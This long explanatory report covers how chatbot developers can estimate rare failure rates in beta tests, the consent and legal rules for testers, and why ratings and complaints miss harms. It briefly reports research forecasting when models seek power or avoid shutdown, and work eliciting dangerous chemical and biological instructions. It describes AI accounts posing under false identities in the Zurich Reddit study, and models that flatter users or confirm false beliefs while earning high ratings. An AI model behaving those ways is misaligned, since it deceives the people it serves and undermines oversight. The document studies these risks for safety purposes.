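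A short test also covers only part of the year, and people use Claude differently at different times. Anthropic found that personal conversations with Claude rise from around 35 per cent of the total on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, and that requests for sleep advice peak at around five in the morning. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of Claude conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because some students were on holiday. Both groups in an A/B test are tested during the same fortnight, so the comparison is fair, but the result may not hold for the rest of the year.

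### The rule of three

A developer that reads a number of conversations and finds no failures can work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

If a failure strikes a share p of conversations, one conversation is free of it with probability 1 − p. If conversations are independent, n of them are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

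e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

If testers find no failures in n conversations, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 conversations without a failure, that bound is 1 in 1,000. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. If testers find one failure, the 95 per cent bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two failures it is about 6.3/n.

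The rule assumes that the developer sampled the conversations at random from the kind of use its claim covers, that the model stayed the same throughout, and that someone would have noticed every failure. Relying on complaints does not meet the last condition, because many failures go unreported.

In an invented example where the first condition fails, a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 per cent of its conversations with users in crisis and never in any others. Users in crisis are 2 per cent of the public but only 0.2 per cent of the testers, and everyone has the same number of conversations.

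| | Testers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users in crisis | 0.2% | 2% |
| Failure rate across all conversations | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Failures expected in 50,000 conversations | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of seeing none in 50,000 conversations | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |

Suppose a model fails in 1 in 50,000 conversations with beta testers and 1 in 5,000 with the public. A developer that runs a beta of 50,000 conversations and reads every one has a 37 per cent chance of finding no failures. If it finds none, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 50,000, or about 1 in 16,700. This bound holds for the testers, but the public's failure rate is more than three times the bound. The 95 per cent confidence level accounts for chance variation in the testers' conversations but not for whether the testers represent the public.

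A beta ten times as large would contain ten failures on average, so the developer would almost certainly discover the problem. But the estimated failure rate would still be around 1 in 50,000, a tenth of the true public rate. A manager seeing that figure might reasonably decide to delay fixing the problem.

The groups at risk may be smaller than 2 per cent in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so that would be about a million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and warned that its figures could change considerably because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.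 If the model hypothetically answered 1 per cent of those messages dangerously, the failure would occur once in 200,000 messages. The developer would have to read about 600,000 messages, drawn at random from all users, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The affected group may also be small because a model trained on user feedback can learn to behave differently with a few susceptible people.

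### Many conversations from the same people

The rule of three also assumes that conversations are independent of each other, but one person's conversations rarely are. People return to the same subjects, write in the same language and make the same kinds of request, so 20 conversations with one user provide less evidence than one conversation with each of 20 users.

The effective sample size is the number of independent conversations that would provide as much information as the ones the developer has. If each user contributes m conversations, a standard approximation is:

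effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike one user's conversations are in whether the failure occurs. It is 0 if they are no more alike than conversations by different users, and 1 if the failure occurs in either all or none of each user's conversations. Suppose the 50,000 beta conversations came from 2,500 testers who had 20 each.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Upper bound if no failures |
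|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 1 in 16,700 |
| 0.1 | 17,200 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 0.5 | 4,800 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 1 in 830 |

The approximation was derived for averages, so it is only a rough guide when there are no failures. A developer that saw no failures also can't estimate ρ from its own data. The cautious course is to treat each tester as one observation, as in the last row, and to publish the number of testers next to the number of conversations.

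The two numbers can differ greatly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title as Chatterji and colleagues' paper, is based on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 66 per cent of them men. Each person supplied about 160 conversations on average. Even with a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 12,000, and it would be smaller still if a few heavy users supplied much of the total. This reduction matters little for a description of what people use ChatGPT for, but it would matter a great deal for a claim that a failure is rare.

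### Failures too rare for a beta

Even with the right testers, a beta of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a failure that occurs in one conversation in ten million. For a 95 per cent chance, the developer would need 30 million conversations and a way to check all of them. Replaying old conversations with the new model instead of waiting for live ones has its own detection limit.

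A rare failure may still happen often after release. People on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. At that volume, a failure that affected one message in ten million would happen about 260 times a day.

### The size of an A/B test

An A/B test, unlike a search for failures, is meant to show whether the new version is worse than the old one, so the developer needs enough data to tell a real difference from chance. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and 80 per cent is a common target.

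Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2.0 per cent of the answers they rate from the old version and 2.2 per cent of those from the new one. For 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the number of rated answers needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.022 × 0.978) / (0.022 − 0.02)² ≈ 81,000

A standard correction for working with whole counts raises this to about 82,000 rated answers per group. If users rated one answer in a hundred, a rate invented for this example, each group would need 8.2 million answers in total. Repeated ratings from the same people also raise the number of rated answers needed. With five rated answers per user and a ρ of 0.1, each group would need about 115,000.

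The number of rated answers required falls with the square of the difference, so large changes are much easier to detect. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent would need only about 4,000 rated answers in each group. A developer that runs a small test and finds "no significant difference" may have ruled out only a large change. It should state the smallest rise the test could have detected.

Average ratings are also a very poor way to find harm to a small group. In the invented crisis example, if users rated one answer per conversation and gave every piece of dangerous advice a thumbs-down, the public's thumbs-down rate would rise from 2.00 to about 2.02 per cent. Detecting that rise would take about 7.7 million rated answers in each group being compared. By contrast, reading 300 randomly chosen conversations with users in crisis would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

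### Quotas, weighting and oversampling

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance how many testers of each kind to recruit. Daepp and Slaughter did something similar with existing records by sampling at most 250 users from each country and at most 20 conversations from each user. These limits kept countries with many users, and individuals who used the chatbot heavily, from dominating the data. Their sample contained 686,722 conversations from 54,841 people.

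Quotas can leave little evidence from each country. With 250 users and at most 5,000 conversations from a country, a record with no failures could support an upper bound of about 1 in 1,700 on the failure rate there, even if all the conversations were independent. The developer can set quotas only for characteristics it can observe, such as country or language, and volunteers within each category may still be unusual. Daepp and Slaughter excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations because they wanted to study repeat users. A beta with the same rule would exclude people who had one bad experience and never came back.

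Weighting corrects the proportions after the test. In the invented beta, users in crisis appeared at a tenth of their true rate, so the developer could count each of their conversations ten times relative to the others. If the beta contained one failure, the weighted estimate would be close to the true rate of 1 in 5,000. With no failures it would be zero, and with two it would be about 1 in 2,500. The estimate is correct on average, but any single beta could be far off because the result depends on one or two conversations.

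Weighting cannot supply evidence that the beta did not collect. The 50,000 conversations include only about 100 with users in crisis, and a clean record in those 100 gives an upper bound of 3 per cent for that group. Even if the developer knew that nobody else was affected, it could claim only that the public rate was below 2 per cent of 3 per cent, or about 1 in 1,700. This bound is consistent with the true rate of 1 in 5,000, but it is about ten times weaker than the one the developer would have announced if it had ignored who its testers were.

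The most useful remedy in such a case is oversampling, or deliberately collecting many more conversations from the group at risk. If the developer examined 10,000 conversations with users in crisis, it would expect about 100 failures and could estimate the group's failure rate as 1 per cent, give or take 0.2 points. It could then multiply that rate by the group's share of the public to get the overall rate. But the developer would need to know the group's size and find its conversations, and both are difficult when people don't say that they are in crisis.

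The multiplication works only if the oversampled conversations are typical of the group. Many tests use cases chosen because they were hard. For example, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. By OpenAI's automated grading, it behaved as intended in 91 per cent of them, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI selected cases likely to produce bad answers and cautioned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The improvement is good evidence that the update helped with difficult cases, but multiplying the remaining 9 per cent by the number of suicidal users would not show how many of them get a bad answer.

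### Longer tests

A longer beta covers weekends, exam periods and tax deadlines, and gives testers time to find new uses. It is also the only way to observe slow effects directly. But it exposes more people to any flaws in the model, delays the release and makes the developer more likely to patch the model midway.

A longer beta test doesn't broaden the mix of testers unless the developer also recruits different people. The group may become less representative every month, because people who dislike the model keep leaving. If the developer has money for either four more weeks with the same volunteers or two weeks with new users from groups it has barely tested, testing with the new users will usually teach it more about rare failures. Keeping the same volunteers is better for studying dependence on the chatbot, which requires following the same people over time.

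### Extrapolating from the worst observed cases

A count of failures leaves out near misses, such as a prompt that got a safe answer in the beta but would get a dangerous one in 1 per cent of attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses to forecast failures that did not appear in a small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

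Suppose a developer measures the elicitation probability of 1,000 prompts. The most dangerous 1 in 100 have a probability of at least 0.1 per cent, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 reaches 1 per cent. The developer converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumes that near the top of the range this score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. From the two measured values, the developer can then forecast a probability of 4.6 per cent for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 13 per cent for the worst in 100,000. The real method uses the same reasoning but fits a line to the ten highest scores instead of two points. A developer can therefore predict that some users will get a dangerous answer after release, even if the model answered every prompt safely in the beta.

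Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking several Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but much better than no forecast. The method underestimated the worst case in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole set of prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure a developer who should be worried.

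The method also predicted well when a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown, but only in multiple-choice questions. Most of the chemical and biological forecasts were of the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, the forecasts were right in 75 per cent of cases about whether the worst prompt would produce useful instructions more than half the time. That version takes more compute because the model must answer each prompt at least 100 times.

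The largest gap that Jones and colleagues tested between the small set of prompts and the large one was a factor of 1,000. For a beta of a million messages followed by a year of use at ChatGPT's 2025 volume, the factor would be nearly a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales but have not shown it. They also drew both sets from the same source, in most cases prompts that another model had written, and did not study what happens when the public's requests differ from the testers'. In the invented beta, only about 100 of the 50,000 conversations involved a user in crisis. The developer might easily measure 1,000 prompts with only two from such users. The ten highest scores would then probably come from other users, whose conversations reveal nothing about the failure.

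## Consent and protection for testers and for people outside the test

A developer that deliberately collects conversations with users in crisis will learn more about the people most at risk, but it will also expose more of them to a model it has doubts about. It then has to decide whether to tell them about its doubts. Telling them may change how they use the model, which would affect the test results.

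### What testers need to know and what developers tell them

Informed consent means that a person agrees to take part after learning whatever would reasonably affect the decision, and can refuse without losing anything they already had. A beta tester would need to know that the model is under test, which failures the developer suspects, what data the developer records, who reads it, whether it will be used to train models, and how to leave the test.

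Developers' standard terms partly cover consent and protection for testers. Under its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, OpenAI offers beta services "as-is" for testing and evaluation and doesn't guarantee that they will be free of errors or that users' content will be secure. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which apply to business customers, include a warning that beta services "may not be suitable for production use" and limit Anthropic's liability for them to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is less.

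These clauses mainly settle who pays when something goes wrong. They don't name any particular failure, so a tester can't tell whether to expect a lost file or bad medical advice. Developers often publish more detail in a model's safety report, but few testers are likely to look for it.

In its privacy notice for Gemini, Google tells users that human reviewers, including some from outside contractors, see some of the data, and asks them not to enter "confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Anthropic trains on business customers' data if they turn on Development Partner Mode. But for models it designates as "Covered Models", it may keep and review customers' prompts and the model's answers, even if it had promised a customer not to retain such data.

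Neither company's beta clause explains how to leave a test, and many users never separately decide to join one. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, include the sentence "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms." A user whom OpenAI randomly assigns to a new version has therefore accepted the terms, possibly without knowing about the test.

### Ordinary improvement or research on people

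One view is that testing a product on its users is a normal part of improving it, and that accepting the terms of service is enough consent. Every software company does this. If a developer may give a new model to all its users without asking, it seems odd to require consent for giving it to two per cent of them first, which exposes fewer people and produces better evidence. Constant requests for consent would also teach users to click through them.

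The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended corporate experiments in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), arguing that people scrutinise a comparison of two practices more harshly than either practice imposed on everyone without evidence. In survey experiments by Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), participants often objected to a randomised comparison even when they found both options acceptable.

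The opposing view is that a test meant to reveal harm is research on people and needs informed consent and outside review, whoever runs it. The developer knows of possible harms that users don't, and it profits from an early release, so it shouldn't be the only party to decide whether the risk to users is reasonable. Hardly anyone reads terms of service, and a general permission to improve a product doesn't describe any specific danger.

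Meyer's argument is convincing only when both versions are acceptable as far as anyone knows. A test of shorter answers, for example, doesn't need an ethics committee. But a developer that suspects its new model encourages delusions doesn't meet that condition. Releasing that model to everyone untested would be worse than testing it secretly, but the developer could also keep the old model or ask for volunteers, so a secret test still isn't acceptable. A reasonable dividing line is whether the developer knows something about the new version that would make a sensible user hesitate to try it.

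### Facebook in 2014 and Reddit in 2025

In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds for a week. It left out some posts with positive words for one group and some posts with negative words for another. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, by about 0.1 percentage points, and slightly more negative ones.

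Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had accepted Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". Critics replied that nobody could have understood from the policy that Facebook might try to alter their mood. Forbes reported that Facebook did not add research to the policy's list of uses until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had collected the data and Hancock had seen only results.

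The journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but did not retract the paper. It acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on human research. Facebook said it had communicated badly, and in October 2014 it announced an internal review process for sensitive research. The best argument in Facebook's defence is that the effect on each person was tiny, but Facebook couldn't have been certain of that beforehand, because it ran the experiment to find out whether there was an effect.

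The second case went wrong despite a university ethics review. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the target's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts.

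The researchers told the moderators about the test only after collecting the data. They argued that it had to be secret because people who knew they were debating a machine would respond differently. This was methodologically correct, but the moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

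The researchers had kept the experiment secret to make the results realistic. After the moderators made it public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action and the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, so the researchers gave up their plan to publish.

Facebook at least had a contract with the people it studied, while the Reddit users had no agreement with the Zurich researchers. In a chatbot beta, the Reddit users would be closer to a stranger who receives an email from somebody else's AI agent than to a tester. The Zurich case also suggests that an outside reviewer needs the power to stop a test, because researchers can ignore advice.

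### European law

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act set explicit rules on consent to testing. They apply to high-risk AI systems, a legal category based mainly on what a system is for. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment as examples of areas covered. A provider that meets certain conditions may test such a system on real people before putting it on the market.

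*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) gives the current text of the Act's rules on testing. The provider must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. A test may last up to six months and may be extended once, by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The provider must report serious incidents and then either fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test. It is also liable for damage under ordinary liability law.

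Under Article 61, people must freely consent before they take part, after learning about the test's nature and aims, any inconvenience to them, the expected duration, their rights and how to have a decision reversed. The provider must also give them a contact and a dated copy of their consent. They may leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and may ask the provider to delete their personal data immediately and permanently. The main exception is for law enforcement, where a provider may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Such a test must not negatively affect the people involved.

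These conditions are stricter than anything in the product terms above, but Article 61 doesn't explicitly require the provider to name the failures it suspects. A market surveillance authority is also not an ethics committee, and Article 60 leaves any ethical review to other laws.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the scope of real-world testing by extending Article 60 to high-risk systems in additional regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states permit similar tests for another group of products, including vehicles, if they first adopt a framework for doing so. The Omnibus did not amend Article 61, and tests under Article 60a also require informed consent.

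These rules don't cover most chatbot betas, for two reasons. A general chatbot isn't intended for a high-risk use, even if some people ask it for career advice. And Article 60 concerns tests before a system goes on the market, while a beta that anyone can use, even for free, probably counts as already on the market. A chatbot built to screen job applicants would be intended for a high-risk use, but the Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment by 16 months, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Until those duties apply, a developer may find it easier to release such a system than to test it under Article 60.

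The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly every chatbot beta in the EU, because conversations contain personal data. The developer has to tell users why it processes their data, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. If the risks are likely to be high, it has to assess them in advance. It also needs a legal basis, which doesn't have to be consent. Many companies rely on "legitimate interests", which permits processing that is necessary for a company's purposes unless the user's interests outweigh them. Users may object to processing on this basis.

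The GDPR gives health data stronger protection, so a developer that wants to study conversations about suicidal thoughts will usually need to get explicit consent or qualify for one of a few narrow exceptions. Consent to the use of data is also separate from consent to take part in a test, as the European Commission's *Recital 141* states for tests under the AI Act. The GDPR doesn't regulate the quality of a model's answers, so a developer could handle every conversation lawfully while its model gives a user dangerous advice.

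### US rules and the ARIA contrast

The main US rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, require informed consent and approval by an institutional review board in most cases. They apply to research that certain federal agencies conduct or fund. A company that tests its own chatbot with its own money is usually outside them, even if the test is risky. If the company works with a university, that university's board may review the test, but in the Facebook study the university concluded that its board had nothing to review.

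Some other laws apply to private firms. The Food and Drug Administration regulates clinical studies of medical devices regardless of who funds them. Maryland has extended the federal research rules to all human-subjects research in the state, and the law professor James Grimmelmann argued that Facebook had broken that law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, so a false promise in a beta notice could be illegal even if giving no notice would have been legal.

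A small government test can require more review than a large commercial one. NIST's ARIA pilot involved harmless questions about meals and television. Even so, according to *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), every test with users had to follow human-subject protocols and get approval from NIST's Research Protections Office before anyone enrolled. A company would not need approval from any US research board to give an unfinished model to a million people who might ask it about suicide.

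Federal law doesn't prevent a company from sending only its riskiest tests to an independent panel. Prior approval isn't always worth the delay, and a full review of every model update would overwhelm any board.

### Minors, users in crisis and bystanders

Children can't give valid consent the way adults can. US research rules generally require a parent's permission and the agreement of any child old enough to give it. When an online service relies on consent to process a child's data, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation if the child is under 16, though member states may lower that age to 13. Article 60 of the AI Act requires "appropriate" protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability but doesn't define "appropriate".

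Excluding minors from the beta is the simplest way to protect them, but if the developer then releases the model to teenagers, it will not have been tested with them first. It would be safer to keep known minors on the existing version while specialists in adolescent health test the new one, and then run a small supervised study with teenagers whose parents have given permission. Some teenagers will give a false age and join the beta anyway, so the developer should also check for conversations that appear to involve a child.

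Users in crisis are harder to protect because someone may agree to a test while calm and need help weeks later. Someone who is thinking about suicide shouldn't have to read a consent form before getting help. The developer can switch conversations with users in crisis to whichever version has done best in expert tests, and tell users about this in advance. That may be the new version, as it was in OpenAI's tests of its updated GPT-5 on conversations about suicide.

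Switching removes most conversations with users in crisis from the beta, so the developer loses evidence about the group it most needs to understand. It has to get that evidence from clinicians, volunteers who have recovered from a crisis, and past conversations it may lawfully use.

A beta test can involve people who never agreed to it. A tester may paste in a friend's private messages, upload a photograph of a colleague or ask an agent to negotiate with a landlord. The tester's consent doesn't cover these people, and the AI Act's consent requirement applies only to participants. OpenAI makes users responsible for supervising its agents and for what the agents do on their behalf. That is reasonable when a user gives a reckless instruction, but much less so when the agent ignores a sensible one, because the developer chose to test it outside the laboratory and usually knows more about its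 weaknesses.

There is a good argument that bystander consent is an impossible standard. People on the pavement don't consent to each new car model, and an agent that had to send a consent form before every email would be useless. Society instead protects pedestrians through safety standards, insurance and liability. Carmakers also test brakes on closed tracks before driving in traffic, and a developer can similarly test an agent on simulated inboxes and shops before it uses real ones.

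If bystanders can't consent, the developer has to protect them by limiting what the model can do. During a beta, an agent should need the tester's approval before it contacts a stranger, spends money or deletes anything other people use. Its messages should identify it as an AI under test and include an address for complaints. The developer should also agree to repair any damage the agent causes. If a mistake could seriously injure someone or couldn't be reversed, the tester's permission isn't enough to justify the test.

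### How consent changes the evidence

A notice to testers can distort a result. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 per cent of conversations, and users report one case in a hundred. In 10,000 conversations there would be 1,000 cases of flattery and 10 reports. Now suppose the developer tells testers that it suspects flattery. Half of them start asking for blunt answers, which halves the rate in their conversations, and all of them become more alert and report one case in five.

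| | Without a specific notice | With a specific notice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases of flattery | 1,000 | 750 |
| Reports from users | 10 | 150 |

Reports rise fifteenfold even though the model flatters people less often. A developer that compared them with reports from an earlier, unannounced test would conclude that the new model was far worse. The notice therefore helps the developer find failures but biases any estimate of how often they occur.

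Consent also affects who joins the test. If 40 per cent of ordinary users accept an invitation but only 10 per cent of users in crisis do, users in crisis will make up about 0.5 per cent of testers when they are 2 per cent of the public. The developer should record how many people refuse and, where the law allows, what they use the model for.

A developer can reduce the first bias without deceiving anyone. It can give every tester the same list of possible failures, including the one it suspects, and tell a random half which failure worries it most. Comparing the two halves gives an estimate of how much that knowledge changes testers' behaviour. The developer can also ask testers to agree to some details being withheld until the test ends.

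The conditions under which US review boards may waive consent are a sensible guide to how much a beta test can withhold from testers. The risk must be minimal, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, people's rights and welfare must not suffer, and the researchers should explain the study afterwards where appropriate. A test of whether users notice a slightly more flattering tone might qualify, but a test of whether a model worsens delusions would be too risky, even if withholding information made it more realistic.

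### A notice and withdrawal procedure

For small changes with no suspected harm, a permanent notice that the developer compares versions, with a setting to opt out, is probably enough. When the developer suspects something more serious, it should ask before the first test conversation. The notice can still be short. One for an invented test might read:

> This is a test version of our assistant. The test ends on 30 June. In our checks, this version sometimes agreed with people who were wrong, including about their health. It may have other faults that we haven't found. We keep test conversations for 90 days. Software scans all of them, and trained reviewers read about one in a thousand. We won't train models on your conversations unless you agree separately. You can return to the standard version at any time and delete your test conversations.

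The buttons for accepting and refusing the test should be equally prominent, and people who refuse should keep the standard version with all its features. Permission to train on conversations needs its own button, because someone may be happy to try a model but not want a conversation about their divorce used to train it. A beta label should stay on the screen throughout the test. If the developer discovers a new serious failure, gives the model new tools or extends the test, it should ask for consent again.

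Testers should be able to leave the test with one click. The change should apply from their next message, without ending the conversation, and the developer should then offer to delete their test data. Deletion is much easier if no model has trained on the data, so the developer should wait until the test and a short withdrawal period are over before training on any conversations.

Deletion also makes it harder to account for testers who leave. Suppose a failure affects 20 of 1,000 testers, and 10 of those 20 leave and delete everything. The remaining data contain 10 affected people out of 990, about half the true rate. The developer can still keep an anonymous count of departures from each version, and can ask people why they are leaving without requiring an answer. An unexpected rise in departures should prompt an investigation even if the remaining testers are satisfied.

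Before a test of a suspected serious harm begins, someone outside the product team should approve the notice, the limits on the model and the findings that would end the test. That reviewer should see incident reports while the test runs and have the authority to stop it. Afterwards, the developer should tell testers, including those who left early and still want to know, what it found and what it changed.

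## What ratings and complaints measure

If a beta has proper consent and a visible button for reporting problems, and a month passes without a serious complaint, the model may have behaved well, or it may have failed in ways that users didn't notice, didn't mind or didn't bother to report. Good ratings are also ambiguous, because they measure whether users were pleased, and people can be pleased with an answer that harms them.

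### The reporting chain

A developer hears about a model's failure from users only if a user notices it, considers it a fault, and takes the trouble to report it. The reporting rate, which is the share of actual failures that some user reports, is therefore the product of the chances of these three steps.

In an invented example, a model gives bad advice in 50 of 50,000 conversations. Users notice something odd in 30 per cent of those cases, half of the users who notice consider it a fault, and 5 per cent of those users report it:

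reporting rate = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0075, or 0.75 per cent

If a model fails in 50 of 50,000 conversations and users report 0.75 per cent of failures, the developer should expect about 0.4 reports and has a 69 per cent chance of receiving none. By the rule of three, a developer that received no reports could calculate an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(50,000 × 0.0075), or 1 in 125, but only if it knew the reporting rate. If it had read every conversation and found no failures, the upper bound would be 1 in 16,700.

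Reporting rates also differ between failures. In the next invented example, each failure occurs 1,000 times.

| Failure | Chance the user notices | Chance they consider it a fault | Chance they report it | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 40 |
| Inventing a fact | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Flattering the user | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |

A developer that ranked these problems by the number of complaints would think refusals were 20 times as common as flattery. It might then ignore the flattery and train the model to refuse less.

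Users also report conversations in which the model did nothing wrong. If they reported 1 in 10,000 good conversations, the beta in the first example would produce about 12 mistaken reports for every genuine one. Someone therefore has to read each reported conversation before counting it as a failure.

### How often users report problems

No public study appears to have measured what share of known chatbot failures users report. The closest evidence is on how often people use feedback buttons.

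*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding chatbot inside Google over nine weeks. In about 6,300 conversations containing 36,000 turns, they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only about 200 turns, or 0.6 per cent. A language model judged that about 7 per cent of turns, or around 2,500, expressed negative sentiment, which Nam and colleagues took as a reaction to the previous answer. Even if all 200 ratings had been thumbs-downs for the answers that provoked those reactions, they would have covered only about 8 per cent of such answers. The 5 per cent in the invented example is therefore not especially pessimistic.

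Users may also complain to the chatbot without telling its developer. In 40,000 sampled sessions with AI assistants, *UXBench* (2026) found 65 uses of the dislike button and 199 complaints typed into the chat. Users also repeated a request in 10,337 cases and rephrased one in 4,773. Some of these cases aren't failures, since someone who enjoyed a poem may repeat the request to get another. But a developer that counted only dislikes would miss most of the complaints that users typed.

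Silence is also poor evidence of failure. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25 per cent of user messages and explained that satisfied users often end the conversation without giving any. In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020), a study of a voice assistant, trained annotators judged that most users who didn't answer a request for feedback had had a satisfactory experience.

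Drug-safety researchers have measured reporting rates by searching intensively for side effects and checking how many had been reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

Even serious harm often goes unreported. In the general-practice studies that made the comparison, the median unreported share was 95 per cent for all drug side effects and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In hospital studies, it was 95 per cent for serious side effects. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4 per cent of 674 episodes were reported to the national monitoring programme.

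Some problems go unreported because nobody recognises them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed health professionals, 55 of whom had never reported a side effect. Of those, 43 said they would have reported one if they had ever suspected one. They may have overstated their willingness to report, but if their answers were accurate, an easier form would not have produced any more reports from them.

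The 94 per cent figure shouldn't be applied directly to chatbots. Doctors and nurses are trained to recognise side effects, and a rash is easier to see than a subtly wrong answer, so chatbot users may report a smaller share of failures. But pressing a button takes much less effort than filling in a medical form. The comparison does support the narrower conclusions that voluntary reports can miss most cases even when the harm is severe, and that measuring the shortfall requires an independent count.

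A developer can estimate how often users report failures by having graders read a random sample of conversations. Suppose graders read 20,000 conversations and find 200 failures, three of which users had reported. The estimated reporting rate is 1.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 4 per cent, which is imprecise but much better than a guess. The developer should estimate the rate separately for each type of failure, because the rate for refusals is a poor guide to the rate for flattery.

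### When users approve of bad behaviour

Low reporting rates would matter less if ratings at least fell when a model behaved badly. For some failures, they appear to rise.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead someone astray:

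- Reality distortion potential means that the user could come away with false beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed that their family was spying on them.
- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential means that the user lets Claude make important personal decisions or write personal messages that they send unchanged.

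Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe reality distortion potential, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

Sharma and colleagues graded a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation.

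They then looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. The share of thumbs-ups was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted or made a value judgement against their own values, which they often showed by expressing regret. This is probably because people mark a conversation down only once they realise that something went wrong, and most users who had adopted a false belief showed no sign of realising it.

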